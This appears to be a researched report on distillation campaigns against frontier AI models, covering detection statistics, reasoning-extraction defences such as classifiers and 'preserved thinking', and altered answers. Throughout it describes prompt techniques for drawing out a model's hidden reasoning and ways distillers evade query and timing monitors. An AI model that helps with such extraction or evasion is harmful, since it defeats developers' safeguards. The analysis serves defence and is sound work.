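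Distillers have since tried to get the reasoning into the part of the reply that the developer doesn't summarize. DeepSeek gave Claude a finished answer and asked it to imagine and write out the reasoning behind it, step by step. Claude's new explanation may differ from the hidden trace, but a student model can still imitate it. The Frontier Model Forum describes two other approaches. A distiller can submit its own chain of reasoning and ask the model to criticize and improve it, or have the model grade an answer and explain in full how it reached the grade. These requests also have ordinary uses, so a developer can't refuse them all. This is why Anthropic built classifiers to detect prompts that elicit reasoning, in addition to hiding the trace.

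### Which recommendations already had a counterpart

Each of the three immediate actions the agencies ask for had some counterpart in AI companies' defenses before September 2026, but only detection was well established. The table leaves out xAI because the company has not described its measures.

| Recommendation | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | In use: classifiers and tools for finding coordinated accounts | In use: investigations leading to bans | In use: real-time recognition |
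| Response alteration | Promised | None disclosed | Possibly in use, method undisclosed |
| Sharing intelligence | In use, with laboratories, cloud providers and authorities | In use with Microsoft | General findings published |
| Access control | In use: account checks, regional and ownership bans | In use: identity checks, regional ban | In use: account blocking |
| Output obfuscation, as hidden reasoning | In use | In use | In use |

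SecureWorld calls the agencies' requests on detection "fairly conventional extensions" of the anomaly detection that security teams already do. Toner, a former OpenAI board member who now runs a Georgetown University research center, treats distillation as one kind of misuse among several. Companies already monitor their models for people planning cyberattacks or running scams, with what Toner calls "mixed success". Toner expects many measures against distillation to also flag legitimate customers. None of the February disclosures mentions the agencies' most specific suggestion, comparing what a subscriber pays with how much they use.

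Of the remaining measures, Anthropic clearly used logging, since it could not have traced the campaigns without records. The companies did not mention ensembles or differential privacy as defenses against distillation, which is unsurprising because neither would help much.

Anthropic shared indicators and OpenAI worked with Microsoft, but these efforts were partial, and neither company named aggregators among its partners. The Frontier Model Forum gives all three companies another channel for sharing. Uren (2026), in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, thought the sharing and best practices promised in NSTM-4 would make some difference but would not stop Chinese laboratories, because the technology is worth too much to them.

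The agencies' advice on altering responses went furthest beyond what companies had disclosed. Anthropic was still developing its safeguards in February, and Google had revealed only that its defenses could make a student model worse. Neither company had said that it would give suspected distillers poorer answers without telling them.

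## How can a developer tell a distillation campaign from heavy ordinary use?

Before banning an account or altering the answers it receives, a developer has to decide whether the account is distilling. NSA, CISA and FBI list warning signs, but honest customers also show each of them. A developer can judge more accurately by combining signs and comparing accounts with one another, and a few researchers have measured how well this works.

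### The warning signs and their innocent causes

One sign is usage that would cost far more at API rates than the customer's subscription does. A subscription costs the same however heavily the customer uses it, so a distiller gets the cheapest data by using each one up to its limit. But a programmer who leaves a coding agent working on a large project can also use that much, and so can a five-person firm that shares one login. The comparison doesn't help with API customers who pay by the token, because their bill rises with their use.

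The agencies also want developers to notice new accounts that go straight to maximum use. A distiller has its software ready before it opens an account, and the developer might ban the account while it sits idle. Most people start with a few questions and build up, but a company moving a finished product over from another provider's model starts with heavy use, as does a researcher who opens an account to run a single benchmark. A patient distiller can avoid showing this sign by using each account lightly for a couple of weeks first.

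Activity around the clock, which Paganini describes as usage without the idle periods a human would produce, is probably the weakest sign of a distillation campaign. It shows that a program is sending the requests, but that is normal for an API. A coding agent may work through the night, and a shop's customer-service chatbot may answer buyers in every time zone.

An account that connects from many internet addresses and devices may belong to a team of distillers who share it, or to a proxy network that sends requests through different servers. It may also belong to a company whose software runs on dozens of cloud servers with one API key, or to a consultant with a phone, two laptops and a VPN.

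A stolen API key can also make an innocent customer's account look like part of a distillation campaign. Unit 42, the threat research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, has dealt with cases in which criminals found exposed keys and used them in a transfer station within minutes, running up nearly a million dollars in charges. The victim's account then shows new addresses, constant activity and enormous use at the same time. The developer should cut off the key, but warn the account's owner rather than ban them.

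Distillers also send huge numbers of requests on one topic, because a student model needs many examples of a skill to learn it. Anthropic's example is a prompt that tells Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its conclusions with "complete and transparent reasoning". One such request is not unusual, but a pattern appears when variations of it arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts.

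According to SecureWorld, the agencies say that distillers send thousands to millions of queries on a single topic, "far exceeding legitimate use". The claim is fair for millions of queries, but legitimate users also send thousands. GSM8K, a standard benchmark of school mathematics, has more than 1,300 test questions, so a researcher who runs it five times to average out chance sends over 6,500 queries on that one topic. An insurer that uses a model to summarize 200,000 claims sends the same instructions 200,000 times.

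Finally, accounts in a campaign may have similar payment or registration details. Finding a different card, name and phone number for each of several hundred accounts is tedious and expensive, so operators reuse them, as DeepSeek did with its payment methods. But a company that buys accounts for 50 employees may also pay with one card and register them all on the same afternoon. Shared details are therefore good evidence that accounts belong together, but much weaker evidence that their owner is running a distillation campaign.

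### How much it helps to combine signs

Paganini points out that any one of these signals alone might mean nothing, and that the agencies are relying on the combination. An example using only invented numbers shows why even a very accurate test is not enough on its own.

Suppose a developer has 1,000,000 accounts, of which 1,000 are distilling its model. Its prompt-based test catches 90 percent of distillers and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of everyone else. The test flags 900 distillers, but it also flags 999 of the 999,000 honest accounts. Only 47 percent of the flagged accounts are distillers, because there are 999 honest accounts for every distiller.

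The developer then checks the 1,899 flagged accounts with a second test, based on payment details, which catches 90 percent of distillers and wrongly flags 1 percent of honest accounts. If the two tests are independent, 810 distillers and about 10 honest accounts remain on the list, so 99 percent of the remaining accounts are distillers, but the developer now misses 190 distillers instead of 100.

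Each independent test multiplies the odds that a flagged account is distilling by the test's detection rate divided by its false-positive rate. The odds here start at 1 to 999. The prompt test multiplies them by 0.9/0.001 = 900, which gives 900 to 999. The payment test then multiplies them by 0.9/0.01 = 90, which gives about 81 to 1. On its own, the payment test would have flagged almost 10,000 honest accounts, but it is very useful for checking a list the prompt test has already shortened.

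Anthropic's two-stage classifier is the best-documented system, and the company reports that its false-positive rate is below 0.1 percent, according to *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, an article by 许 on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn. The share of flagged accounts that are guilty also depends on how common distillation is, which no developer knows exactly. If only 100 of the million accounts distilled, the prompt test, with a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent, would flag 90 of them and about 1,000 honest accounts, so only about 8 percent of the flagged accounts would be guilty.

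The calculation also assumes that honest accounts that fail one test are no more likely than other honest accounts to fail the second. This is seldom true in practice, because one innocent cause often produces several warning signs. A company that runs coding agents on cloud servers, for example, will show heavy use, constant activity and many addresses. Suppose half of the 999 honest accounts belong to companies that fail both tests because of how they set up their accounts. About 500 honest accounts would then stay on the list with the 810 distillers, and the distillers' share of the list would fall from 99 percent to 62 percent.

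A developer therefore learns most from signs that have different causes. Once it knows that an account is unusually busy, it learns little from seeing that the account is also busy at 4 a.m., but a lot from seeing that it shares a payment card with 300 accounts that all send variations of one prompt.

Lee (2026), in *Inference-Layer Security*, compares a distilling session with an honest "power user" on eleven features. The two overlap on five and partly on a sixth. The figures come from a simulation and reflect Lee's assumptions, because no public set of labeled traffic exists. AI companies have little reason to release one, since it would reveal how much distillation they had missed and show distillers what to avoid. This is a selection:

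| Feature | Distilling session | Honest power user |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions per day | about 4 | about 5 |
| Requests per session | about 33 | about 25 |
| Tokens per session | about 1,800 | about 3,000 |
| Share of use through the API | 95% | 25% |
| Average gap between requests | about 3 seconds | about 12 seconds |
| Standard deviation of the gap | about 8 seconds | about 45 seconds |

The clearest differences are that the distiller uses the API, sends requests at regular intervals and follows a template. Those are marks of a computer program, so many of the differences would probably have disappeared if Lee had compared the distiller with an honest company's overnight batch job. The token counts are also unrealistic. They work out to about 55 per request, while Nathan Lambert's estimate for the campaigns Anthropic disclosed in February implies roughly 9,000 to 25,000 per exchange.

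Lee's more useful finding is that a classifier's measured accuracy can depend heavily on the labels used to score it. Lee trained a classifier to detect several kinds of misuse, including distillation, and scored it from 0 to 1 on how well it caught misuse without raising false alarms. It scored 0.993 against the true labels, which are known in a simulation, but only 0.313 against the incomplete and partly wrong labels that a real safety team would have. Lee assumes that such a team identifies only 10 percent of distilling sessions, typically after about 90 days. If the classifier correctly flags a distiller that the team never confirms, the team counts the flag as a false positive. Any error rate that a company publishes therefore depends on how it decided which accounts were innocent.

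### Why single accounts show so little

Someone who spreads requests across a pool of accounts can keep every account below any sensible threshold. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) cites a case from Anthropic's September threat report in which a reseller passed on almost 300,000 customer requests in ten days through 5,380 accounts. That is about six requests per account per day, fewer than many people send in a morning, so neither the volume nor the hours of a single account would look strange.

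Some campaigns are easier to spot. Anthropic attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to Alibaba, from more than 3,500 accounts, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models*. That averages about 470 exchanges per account per day, enough for a per-account limit to catch many of the accounts, though a busy coding agent might reach the limit too. Khilar notes that Anthropic linked the accounts through a fixed prompt they all used. Comparing accounts therefore revealed more than looking at any one of them.

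Aggregators create the opposite problem, because a single account may carry requests from thousands of customers. Such an account is busy at all hours and sends far more requests than any individual could, so it shows several of the warning signs even if none of those customers is distilling. If one of them is, that customer's requests may be only a small fraction of the total. The agencies' signs work best when each account represents one customer, which isn't the case with pools or aggregators.

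### What researchers have measured

There is little public evidence on detection. Researchers outside the AI companies have no confirmed campaigns to study, so they mix simulated ones into public collections of ordinary queries. Their results show which methods are promising and sometimes why a method is bound to fail, but they can't show how often a developer would catch a real campaign.

Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, judge queries in batches of 1,500. Software first turns each query into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The test then calculates how far the batch differs from a sample of past ordinary traffic:

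MMD² = average k(x, x′) + average k(y, y′) − 2 · average k(x, y)

Here x and x′ are different queries from the batch, y and y′ are different queries from ordinary traffic, and k is a similarity score, close to 1 for queries with nearly the same meaning and close to 0 for unrelated ones. If the batch has the same mix of subjects as ordinary traffic, the terms cancel and the result is near zero. If the batch is full of medical questions, its queries resemble each other much more than they resemble ordinary traffic, and the result rises. The developer sets the alarm level by comparing ordinary batches with one another, so it doesn't need examples of distillation.

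The researchers tried this on 14 pairings of attack queries with normal ones. The test raised a false alarm on 0.3 percent of normal batches and caught every batch that consisted entirely of attack queries. It caught 94 percent of batches in which attack queries made up a tenth of the traffic, and 59 percent when they made up a twentieth. Older detectors, which the researchers adapted to the task, raised false alarms on 7 to 17 percent of normal batches. On five of the pairings, with attack queries at a twentieth of the traffic, the test caught 74 percent of batches of 1,500 queries but only 1 percent of batches of 100.

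These results are probably too favorable, because the normal batches came from the same collections that the researchers used to set the alarm level. Real traffic changes from week to week, and ordinary users also send similar queries, for example when hundreds of students ask about the same homework. In his query study, Khilar ran the same type of test on real conversations and aimed for a false alarm rate of 1 percent. The actual rate was 11.6 percent, and the test caught a simulated mathematics campaign in 60 percent of weeks.

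Khilar tested a monitor for distillation campaigns on WildChat, a public log of conversations with ChatGPT, treating each internet address as an account. The simulated distiller spread about 1,640 queries a week over 50 accounts, so none was unusually busy. The monitor summarizes the subjects each account asks about, then looks for a group of accounts that differ from ordinary traffic in the same direction. Khilar settled the design on earlier data, then tested it once on 17 later weeks. Different versions of the monitor caught campaigns built from a mathematics dataset in 86 to 100 percent of weeks, with false alarms in about 2 percent. In the earlier data, monitors that assessed accounts one at a time caught almost nothing.

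These rates are calculated over weeks, not accounts, so they can't be applied directly to the million-account example. When an alarm goes off, the monitor also lists only some of the campaign's accounts. One version found just 12 to 31 percent of them, though 94 to 100 percent of the accounts it listed did belong to the campaign. Khilar recommends treating an alarm as a lead for a human reviewer.

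A distiller can hide by mixing in ordinary questions. When half of each account's queries were real users' prompts, the most robust version still caught the campaign in 50 to 96 percent of weeks, depending on the setup, and the other two never caught it. Khilar also built campaigns that escaped every version, but the distiller gained less from them. A small student model improved by 10.4 percentage points on a mathematics test after 3,000 easily detected queries, but by at most 4.4 after 3,000 queries from any campaign that escaped. Khilar tested only one very small student and one subject, so hiding could reduce the gain by a quite different amount for a large laboratory.

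The monitor was less reliable with honest customers. When Khilar simulated a team running the GSM8K benchmark from ten accounts, the alarm went off in 87 to 100 percent of weeks, as often as it did for distillation. The monitor detects accounts that concentrate on the same subject, which includes accounts running the same benchmark.

It also failed when distillers were a small minority. They made up at least 14 percent of the accounts in the main tests, but when they made up 2.5 percent or less, Khilar found no version that caught campaigns reliably while keeping false alarms low. In the invented example above, distillers were 0.1 percent of accounts, and the real share may be lower.

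Better engineering cannot fully solve the problem of honest groups that behave like distillers. Khilar proves that if such a group appears in a share π of weeks and its queries follow the same pattern as a campaign's, a test with a false-alarm rate of α can catch the campaign in at most α/π of weeks. For example, if the group appears in one week out of five and the developer tolerates false alarms in 1 percent of weeks, the test can catch at most 5 percent of campaigns, because catching more would also mean flagging the honest group more often. A transfer station may come close to this case if it passes on real users' queries.

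Both teams found that their methods depend on clean records of past traffic. When Liu and colleagues made attack queries 5 percent of the supposedly ordinary sample, false alarms rose to 63 percent. Khilar simulated a distiller that increased its activity slowly, so that the monitor treated the campaign as normal. Detection by the most robust version fell from 98 to 32 percent. This is a practical concern because the agencies date the campaigns to at least late 2024, so developers' logs since then probably contain a good deal of distillation.

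Timing provides evidence that doesn't depend on the prompts. Khilar (2026), in *Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction*, uses only the times when each request arrives and its answer finishes. Suppose eight copies of a distiller's program share 40 accounts, and each copy waits for an answer before sending another request. At most eight accounts are busy at once, and when one falls idle, another soon starts. Khilar measures this turn-taking with the ratio R = Var(N) / Σ Var(Xᵢ), where Xᵢ is the number of requests that account i has in progress and N is the total for the group.

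For unrelated users, R is about 1. In the simplest version of the example, all eight copies are always busy, so each account is busy a fifth of the time and has a variance of 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. The 40 variances add up to 6.4, but the total number of busy accounts is always eight, so its variance and R are both zero.

Timing is most useful for extending a list of known suspects. Khilar started with a fifth of a group's accounts and used timing to rank the others. Within 20 minutes, an account from the group ranked above an unrelated one 92 to 100 percent of the time for several common ways of dividing requests among accounts. Some of these tests used a log with thousands of real accounts from a commercial AI service. A distiller can avoid this detection by tying each copy of its program to one account. Doing so doesn't slow the distiller if usage limits are loose, but it cut the distiller's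 speed to between 55 and 61 percent of normal when limits were tight and the distiller could run few copies at once. Usage limits may therefore help detection even when they don't stop a campaign.

Timing, like prompts, can make an honest company look like a campaign. A business that spreads one queue of jobs over ten of its own API keys produces the same timing pattern, and Khilar's method picked out such a company's accounts as well as it picked out a campaign's. In the query study, Khilar also simulated a more active check, in which the developer slows a suspected group at random times and watches whether the work moves to other accounts. The check caught every campaign that moved its work, but it also flagged honest teams with backup accounts 82 to 98 percent of the time.

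To tell such a team from a distiller, the developer needs to know who owns the accounts and what the owners are building. It can ask a business customer and check the answers, but it cannot ask the people behind a transfer station.

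## How well does protecting a model's reasoning work?

Most US developers show users a summary of a model's reasoning instead of the full trace, but distillers keep trying to get the full trace. On 12 October 2026, about five weeks after the advisory, Anthropic described new defenses for Claude's reasoning and gave figures for how well they work. It also reported an experiment on how much a student model gains from the full trace.

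### What the full trace is worth to a distiller

Anthropic trained student models on either full reasoning traces from Claude Opus 4.8 or summaries of those traces. It then tested them on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bugs and feature requests from open-source software projects, where a model has to change the code so that it passes the project's tests. According to 许, training on full traces led to a score of 80.4 percent (402 problems solved), compared with 71.8 percent (359) for training on summaries.

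The benchmark has only 500 problems, and chance in which problems it includes would typically shift the difference by about 3 points, so this is unlikely to explain a gap of 8.6. Two training runs on the same data can also produce students of slightly different skill, and only repeated runs would show how much that contributes to the gap.

Hiding a model's reasoning takes away a larger share of the distiller's gain when the student is already strong. A student that could already solve 65 percent of the problems gained 15.4 points from full traces and 6.8 from summaries, so hiding the reasoning removed more than half of the gain. A student that started at 40 percent gained 40.4 and 31.8 points, so hiding the reasoning removed only about a fifth. The experiment supports hiding the trace but gives little reason to expect that to stop distillation, since both students still improved with summaries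 alone.

*Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026) found a gap of similar size in a different skill. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B, a small open-weight model, to carry out tasks on websites by imitating Gemini 3 Pro. The student completed 41.5 percent of the tasks in the WebArena benchmark when its training data included the teacher's written reasoning, and 33.6 percent without it. The researchers also tried cutting each passage of reasoning short, and concluded that truncated reasoning may be worse for a student than none.

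When the researchers gave the teacher a larger thinking budget in the same experiment, the student's score fell to 24.4 percent, well below its score with no reasoning in the data. They hypothesize that the teacher did more of its thinking in hidden reasoning and wrote a condensed version in the visible text, which was all the student could learn from. They did not test this separately, and the teacher's actions may have changed as well as its reasoning. If they are right, a summary can be worse training material than its length suggests, because it leaves out the steps that connect one action to the next.

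### Limits on reusing old reasoning

The journalist 郑 wrote in *GPT、Claude 遭遇窃听门* (2026) that in August 2026 researchers reported weaknesses in how the Claude, GPT and Gemini APIs protected hidden reasoning, and that the providers responded.

Anthropic's October account describes three layers of defense, one of which limits what customers can do with reasoning that Claude has already produced. Customers hold this reasoning because their software stores the conversation and sends it back through the API with every new request. The stored conversation includes "thinking blocks", which contain Claude's earlier reasoning in a protected form. Claude can use these blocks to continue that reasoning, but the customer sees at most a summary.

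Anthropic calls the new limits "preserved thinking". According to its technical documentation page *Preserved thinking*, the API now makes two checks when a thinking block is sent back, using a signature attached to the block. One is whether the current model may read the block. For example, Claude Fable 5.1 can use reasoning from the earlier Opus 5, but not the reverse. If the model may not read a block, the API leaves it out without reporting an error.

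The API also checks whether the developer's instructions, the list of tools Claude can use, or any messages before the block have changed since Claude wrote it. Suppose a hotel's booking assistant puts today's date at the top of its instructions. A guest asks about family rooms at 11:50 p.m., and Claude reasons about which ones are free. When the guest asks a follow-up question at 12:05 a.m., the software sends the conversation back with the new date, so Claude's reasoning about the rooms fails the check. The API then either rejects the request or drops the old reasoning, depending on which option the hotel's developer has chosen.

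Together, the checks tie a piece of reasoning to the conversation it came from and to a short list of models. According to 许, they are meant to stop distillers from using proxy networks to try repeatedly to recover the same protected reasoning. For Claude Sonnet 5.5, Anthropic also restricts the reasoning to the organization that made the original request, so an operator who spreads work over hundreds of accounts under different names can no longer move reasoning freely among them.

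The API automatically applies the check on earlier text only to accounts created on or after 31 August 2026. Older accounts get it only if the developer asks, presumably because Anthropic did not want to break products already running. This exception is large, but it should matter less over time because distillers lose accounts to bans and have to open new ones. Meanwhile, it probably makes old accounts more valuable to them than new ones.

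### Blocking requests for the reasoning

Another layer is the two-stage classifier, which looks for and blocks requests meant to draw out protected reasoning. It runs on Claude Sonnet 5.5, Opus 5 and 5.5, and Fable 5 and 5.1. In a typical two-stage design, a quick test screens every request, and a slower, more accurate one examines only those the first flags. If the first test flags 1 percent of 10 million requests, the second runs only 100,000 times.

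The classifier can't easily distinguish attempts to extract Claude's reasoning from legitimate requests for explanation. A teacher may want every step of a proof, and a programmer may want to know why Claude chose one fix over another. Anthropic says the classifier has still caught several new extraction methods, including requests to translate earlier reasoning into another language.

Anthropic puts the classifier's false-positive rate below 0.1 percent, meaning that it blocks fewer than one in a thousand legitimate requests. Because this rate is per request, not per account or customer, someone who sends many requests is more likely to be wrongly blocked at least once. A coding agent might send 200 requests during one task. If the true rate were exactly 0.1 percent and errors fell at random, the chance of at least one wrongful block during the task would be 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 18 percent.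 At 0.01 percent, it would be about 2 percent. Real errors probably don't fall at random, and customers whose work resembles extraction, such as researchers who study how models reason, are likely to be wrongly blocked more often than others.

A low false-positive rate doesn't show how many extraction attempts get through, since a classifier that blocked nothing would also have no false positives. 杨 (2026), in *Anthropic 推出新防护措施，模型蒸馏攻击窃取数据量最高降低 99%*, reports that Anthropic considers the system about as robust against such attempts as the safeguards that keep Claude from helping to make biological weapons are against misuse.

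The same robustness protects better against distillation than against weapons, because a distiller needs thousands of traces, while someone planning an attack with a pathogen might need only a few good answers and could get them from rare failures. If the classifier blocks a share d of attempts, the distiller must make 1/(1 − d) attempts on average for each trace, so blocking 98 percent means 50 attempts per trace. That many failures also make an account easy to notice. The formula assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success, but a distiller who finds a wording that works can repeat it until Anthropic notices and updates the classifier.

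### Making repeated attempts expensive

The remaining layer deals with accounts that keep trying. Anthropic puts stricter usage limits on them, and on 24 September 2026 it resumed charging for some requests that its safeguards block before Claude answers. It charges only for blocks by safeguards with a false-positive rate below 0.1 percent, including those against distillation.

Suppose one extraction attempt in 50 succeeds and each costs one cent to submit. When blocked requests were free, a distiller could collect 100,000 traces for $1,000. Now that blocked requests are charged too, the distiller must pay for all five million attempts, which cost $50,000. That price would deter a hobbyist, but a company training a frontier model could easily afford it. Charges also don't deter a distiller who uses stolen API keys, because the key's owner gets the bill. For large operators, the usage limits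 are probably the more serious obstacle, because they also slow down the search for methods that still work.

Anthropic has also banned tens of thousands of accounts for distillation, often less than two hours after a campaign began, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026). These bans could have shut down only a few networks, since a single proxy network in Anthropic's February disclosure ran more than 20,000 accounts at once.

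The speed is more impressive. Alibaba's accounts averaged about 470 exchanges a day between May and July. At that pace, an account would complete about 40 exchanges in two hours, which is hardly worth the trouble of registering it. Operators who expect a quick ban can send requests faster, but that makes them easier to spot.

### How much less reasoning distillers now extract

Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes Anthropic's report that the number of reasoning tokens extracted by distillers is "10 to 100 times lower than it was before". Anthropic's post opens with the same result, stated as a 90 to 99 percent reduction in harvested data. The wording about reasoning tokens is more exact, because distillers also harvest final answers, code and grades.

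Distillers still get between a hundredth and a tenth of what they used to get, which is a wide range. Nathan Lambert estimated that the campaigns Anthropic disclosed in February collected 150 to 400 billion tokens. A tenfold reduction would leave 15 to 40 billion, and a hundredfold reduction would leave 1.5 to 4 billion. DeepSeek fine-tuned R1 on about 6.4 billion. The comparison is rough because Lambert counted all the text in the exchanges, not only the reasoning, but it suggests that a tenfold reduction could leave a large campaign with enough to train on, whereas a hundredfold reduction probably would not.

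Radar Digital points out that Anthropic calculated the reduction from its own estimates of how many reasoning tokens distillers extracted on its platform. Anthropic can estimate this only for activity it has recognized as distillation. If a distiller switches to a method Anthropic doesn't recognize, the estimate falls just as it would if the distiller had given up.

Suppose distillers took 100 billion reasoning tokens in the months before the new defenses, and Anthropic detected all of them. Afterwards, they took 20 billion, and Anthropic detected 2 billion. Anthropic would report a fiftyfold reduction, when the true reduction was fivefold. Nothing suggests that the gap is this large. But the defenses give distillers a strong reason to disguise their requests better, so the undetected share is more likely to have grown than to have stayed the same.

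The results also cover a short period. Anthropic published them six weeks after it began the automatic check on new accounts and 18 days after it resumed charging for blocked requests. Because it introduced the measures at different times and was banning accounts throughout, the overall figure can't show how much each measure contributed. The advisory came out in the middle of this period, and some of the companies it named may have paused or moved their campaigns because of the advisory rather than Anthropic's defenses.

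Anthropic acknowledges part of this uncertainty. It says that nobody has yet made a highly sophisticated and persistent attempt to get past all the new protections together, and that it doesn't know how long the results will last. Both points matter because the distillers Anthropic described in February adapted quickly. The fairest reading is that the defenses defeated the methods distillers were using in the summer of 2026, and that those methods had accounted for most of the extraction Anthropic could see.

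Some of the extraction may also have moved to other developers' models. Anthropic warns that distillers can switch to a less protected model, and it urges other developers, platforms and companies that run models for customers to build similar defenses. A 99 percent reduction at Anthropic would help US developers as a group much less if the same distillers had switched to collecting reasoning from a competitor.

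### What the defenses cost

Anthropic says it has given up a meaningful amount of revenue by turning away distillers' paid traffic, which came to trillions of tokens. The agencies accuse the Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens. The two figures are compatible because customers pay for both the text they send and the text they receive, and each request in a long conversation resends the earlier text. If the average price were $3 per million tokens, each trillion tokens would bring in $3 million.

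According to 许, Anthropic also concedes that the industry's incentives usually discourage defenses against distillation, because defenses are expensive and distillers are paying customers. This is a problem for the agencies, whose recommendations are voluntary. A developer that follows them loses income immediately, while the benefit of slowing Chinese competitors goes to all US developers, including those that did nothing.

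Preserved thinking creates extra work for some honest customers. Many developers edit earlier parts of a conversation, often to save money. They shorten old search results, summarize the beginning of a long session, or add and remove tools as the work changes. On the newer models, any of these edits can invalidate Claude's earlier reasoning, and Anthropic advises developers to rewrite software that makes them. Nothing changes for people who use Anthropic's own applications, such as Claude Code, or for developers whose software only adds to the end of a conversation.

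Because the check applies only to accounts opened after a certain date, a developer who tests a programming tool with a two-year-old account will see no errors. A customer using the tool with an account opened in September will get an error message, and the developer may not know why. Anthropic offers a test setting that shows developers which blocks would fail.

Customers who switch between models can also lose the reasoning behind earlier work. An application might use Fable 5.1 for the hard part of a task and a cheaper Claude model for the rest. The cheaper model can't read Fable's reasoning, so it has to work from the visible messages alone. The same happens if a classifier blocks a request and the application falls back to an earlier model. If the block was a mistake, the customer may get an answer from a less capable model that also lacks Fable's earlier reasoning.

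That customer may also have to pay for the blocked request. The sums are small for most people, because fewer than 0.1 percent of legitimate requests are affected and there is no answer to pay for. It is still odd to charge customers for Anthropic's mistake when they get nothing in return. The 0.1 percent threshold limits how often this can happen, but Anthropic itself measures whether its classifier meets it.

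Some developers object to hidden reasoning on principle. Earendil, a company that makes programming tools, published *The Session You Cannot Take With You* (2026) a month before the new check took effect. It complains that customers pay for reasoning tokens and get back only encrypted data, with "useless summaries at best". Under Earendil's proposed practical test of who owns a session, a customer should be able to export the record, cancel the old provider's access, and have another company's model carry on with the work. The second model need not continue in exactly the same way, but it should have enough readable information to understand what has happened.

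Hidden reasoning makes that test harder to pass, and under preserved thinking some reasoning can't even move between two of Anthropic's own models. The new model still gets the instructions, messages and results of earlier steps, and can often work out the missing reasoning again with extra work. The loss is greatest in long tasks, where the old reasoning may be the only record of what Claude tried and rejected. Earendil's complaint also raises a question about Anthropic's motives. A record that only one company can read blocks distillers, but it also makes it harder for customers to leave, so Anthropic would have a commercial reason to favor such a design even if nobody were distilling Claude.

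Researchers working on defenses also acknowledge what users lose. Ding, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation*, call replacing traces with brief summaries an aggressive strategy. Anthropic's new layers do not restore anything it withholds from users.

### How the layers compare with the advisory

The NSA, CISA and FBI treat the extraction of reasoning as one of the campaigns' main tactics, and several of their recommendations closely match Anthropic's defenses. Anthropic's classifier is a form of the detection they ask for, and its stricter limits on repeat offenders are query limits that don't affect most honest customers who send many queries.

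Preserved thinking has no real counterpart in the advisory. The measures the agencies took from MITRE ATLAS control who can send requests and what comes back, while preserved thinking controls what a customer can do with the model's output afterwards. Preserved thinking addresses a problem particular to chatbots and agents, which carry their reasoning from one request to the next. The agencies also don't suggest charging for blocked requests.

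The greatest difference is that the agencies prefer quietly altered answers to open blocks, while Anthropic's classifier blocks requests openly. A distiller therefore learns at once that an attempt has failed and can try a different wording. The limits, charges and bans are meant to make this trial and error slow and expensive. Anthropic's results suggest that open blocking can work better than the agencies' preference implies, at least for a few months and when the developer also punishes repeated attempts.

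Detecting attempts to extract a model's reasoning depends on distillers asking for something ordinary customers seldom want, such as Claude's hidden reasoning. But ordinary customers also ask Claude to fix programs, and MiniMax used its huge campaign to seek Claude's skill at programming and using tools, much of which is visible in the finished work. A classifier that looks for reasoning extraction would let most such requests through.

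## Does altering the answers make them worse training data?

The NSA, CISA and FBI suggest five ways to make answers less useful to a suspected distiller: using a weaker model, reasoning less deeply, taking a different but still correct route to the answer, changing the style, and adding random noise through differential privacy. They want these changes to vary from one request to the next, so that distillers' quality checks are less likely to spot them.

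Suppose a distiller asks for the sum of the whole numbers from 1 to 100. The model would normally explain that 1 and 100 make 101, as do 2 and 99, and that fifty such pairs make 5,050. An altered answer might give only the total, or it might add each group of ten numbers, which gives 55, 155 and so on up to 955, and then add those results. It might also keep the original explanation but put it in dense formal prose. A customer who only wanted the total is no worse off with any of these, so the alterations are worthwhile if they make the answers much less useful for training a student model. Most public evidence on whether they do comes from researchers who trained small student models on altered answers to mathematics problems.

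### A weaker model or shallower reasoning

Switching to a weaker model is the simplest alteration, since most developers already run models of several sizes. But a student model trained on the weaker model's answers doesn't always perform worse. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (Ma, Yeoh and colleagues, 2026) reports results for Llama-3.2-3B, a student with 3 billion weights, trained on unaltered solutions from two teacher models to the school mathematics problems in GSM8K. The larger teacher, with 120 billion weights, solved 93.5 percent of the test problems, and the smaller, with 7 billion, solved 88.8 percent. The student scored 54.5 percent after learning from the larger teacher and 57.7 percent after learning from the smaller one.

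Tian and colleagues found something similar with far more data in *Not All Correct Answers Are Equal* (2025). They put the same 1.89 million questions to three teacher models, kept the answers that passed a check, and trained one student model on each teacher's set. The best student learned from AM-Thinking-v1, which has 32 billion weights and is many times smaller than the other two teachers, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B. Equally correct answers can evidently differ in how much a student model learns from them, but a developer can't assume that its smaller model's answers are less useful.

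A weaker teacher should matter more to a company whose model is strong. That company wants solutions to problems its model can't solve, and a weaker teacher solves fewer of them.

The distiller would also notice the switch quickly. Suppose the strong model solves 90 percent of a set of hard problems and the weak one 80 percent. A distiller that knows the answers to 300 of them expects about 270 correct replies and gets about 240, a gap much too large to be chance. If the developer uses the weak model for only one answer in five, the difference shrinks from 10 percentage points to 2, and the distiller needs about 25 times as many test questions, or 7,500. That is still a tiny part of a campaign with millions of requests, and four fifths of the distiller's data is unaffected. Varying the alterations from request to request involves the same trade-off between hiding them and degrading the data.

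There is better evidence that shallower reasoning makes answers worse training data. In Anthropic's experiment, a student model scored 71.8 percent after training on summaries and 80.4 percent after training on full traces. Ma and colleagues tested the most extreme version by training Llama-3.2-3B on only the final answers to the GSM8K problems, and it scored 5.2 percent instead of 57.7 percent.

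Part of this loss may be temporary. Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* that a serious distiller will train its student further after it has imitated the teacher. The distiller will use reinforcement learning, in which the student attempts many problems and is trained to make its successful attempts more likely. In their experiments, students that started from material based on summaries ended up performing about as well as students that started from full traces. These students had 3 billion weights and learned mathematics.

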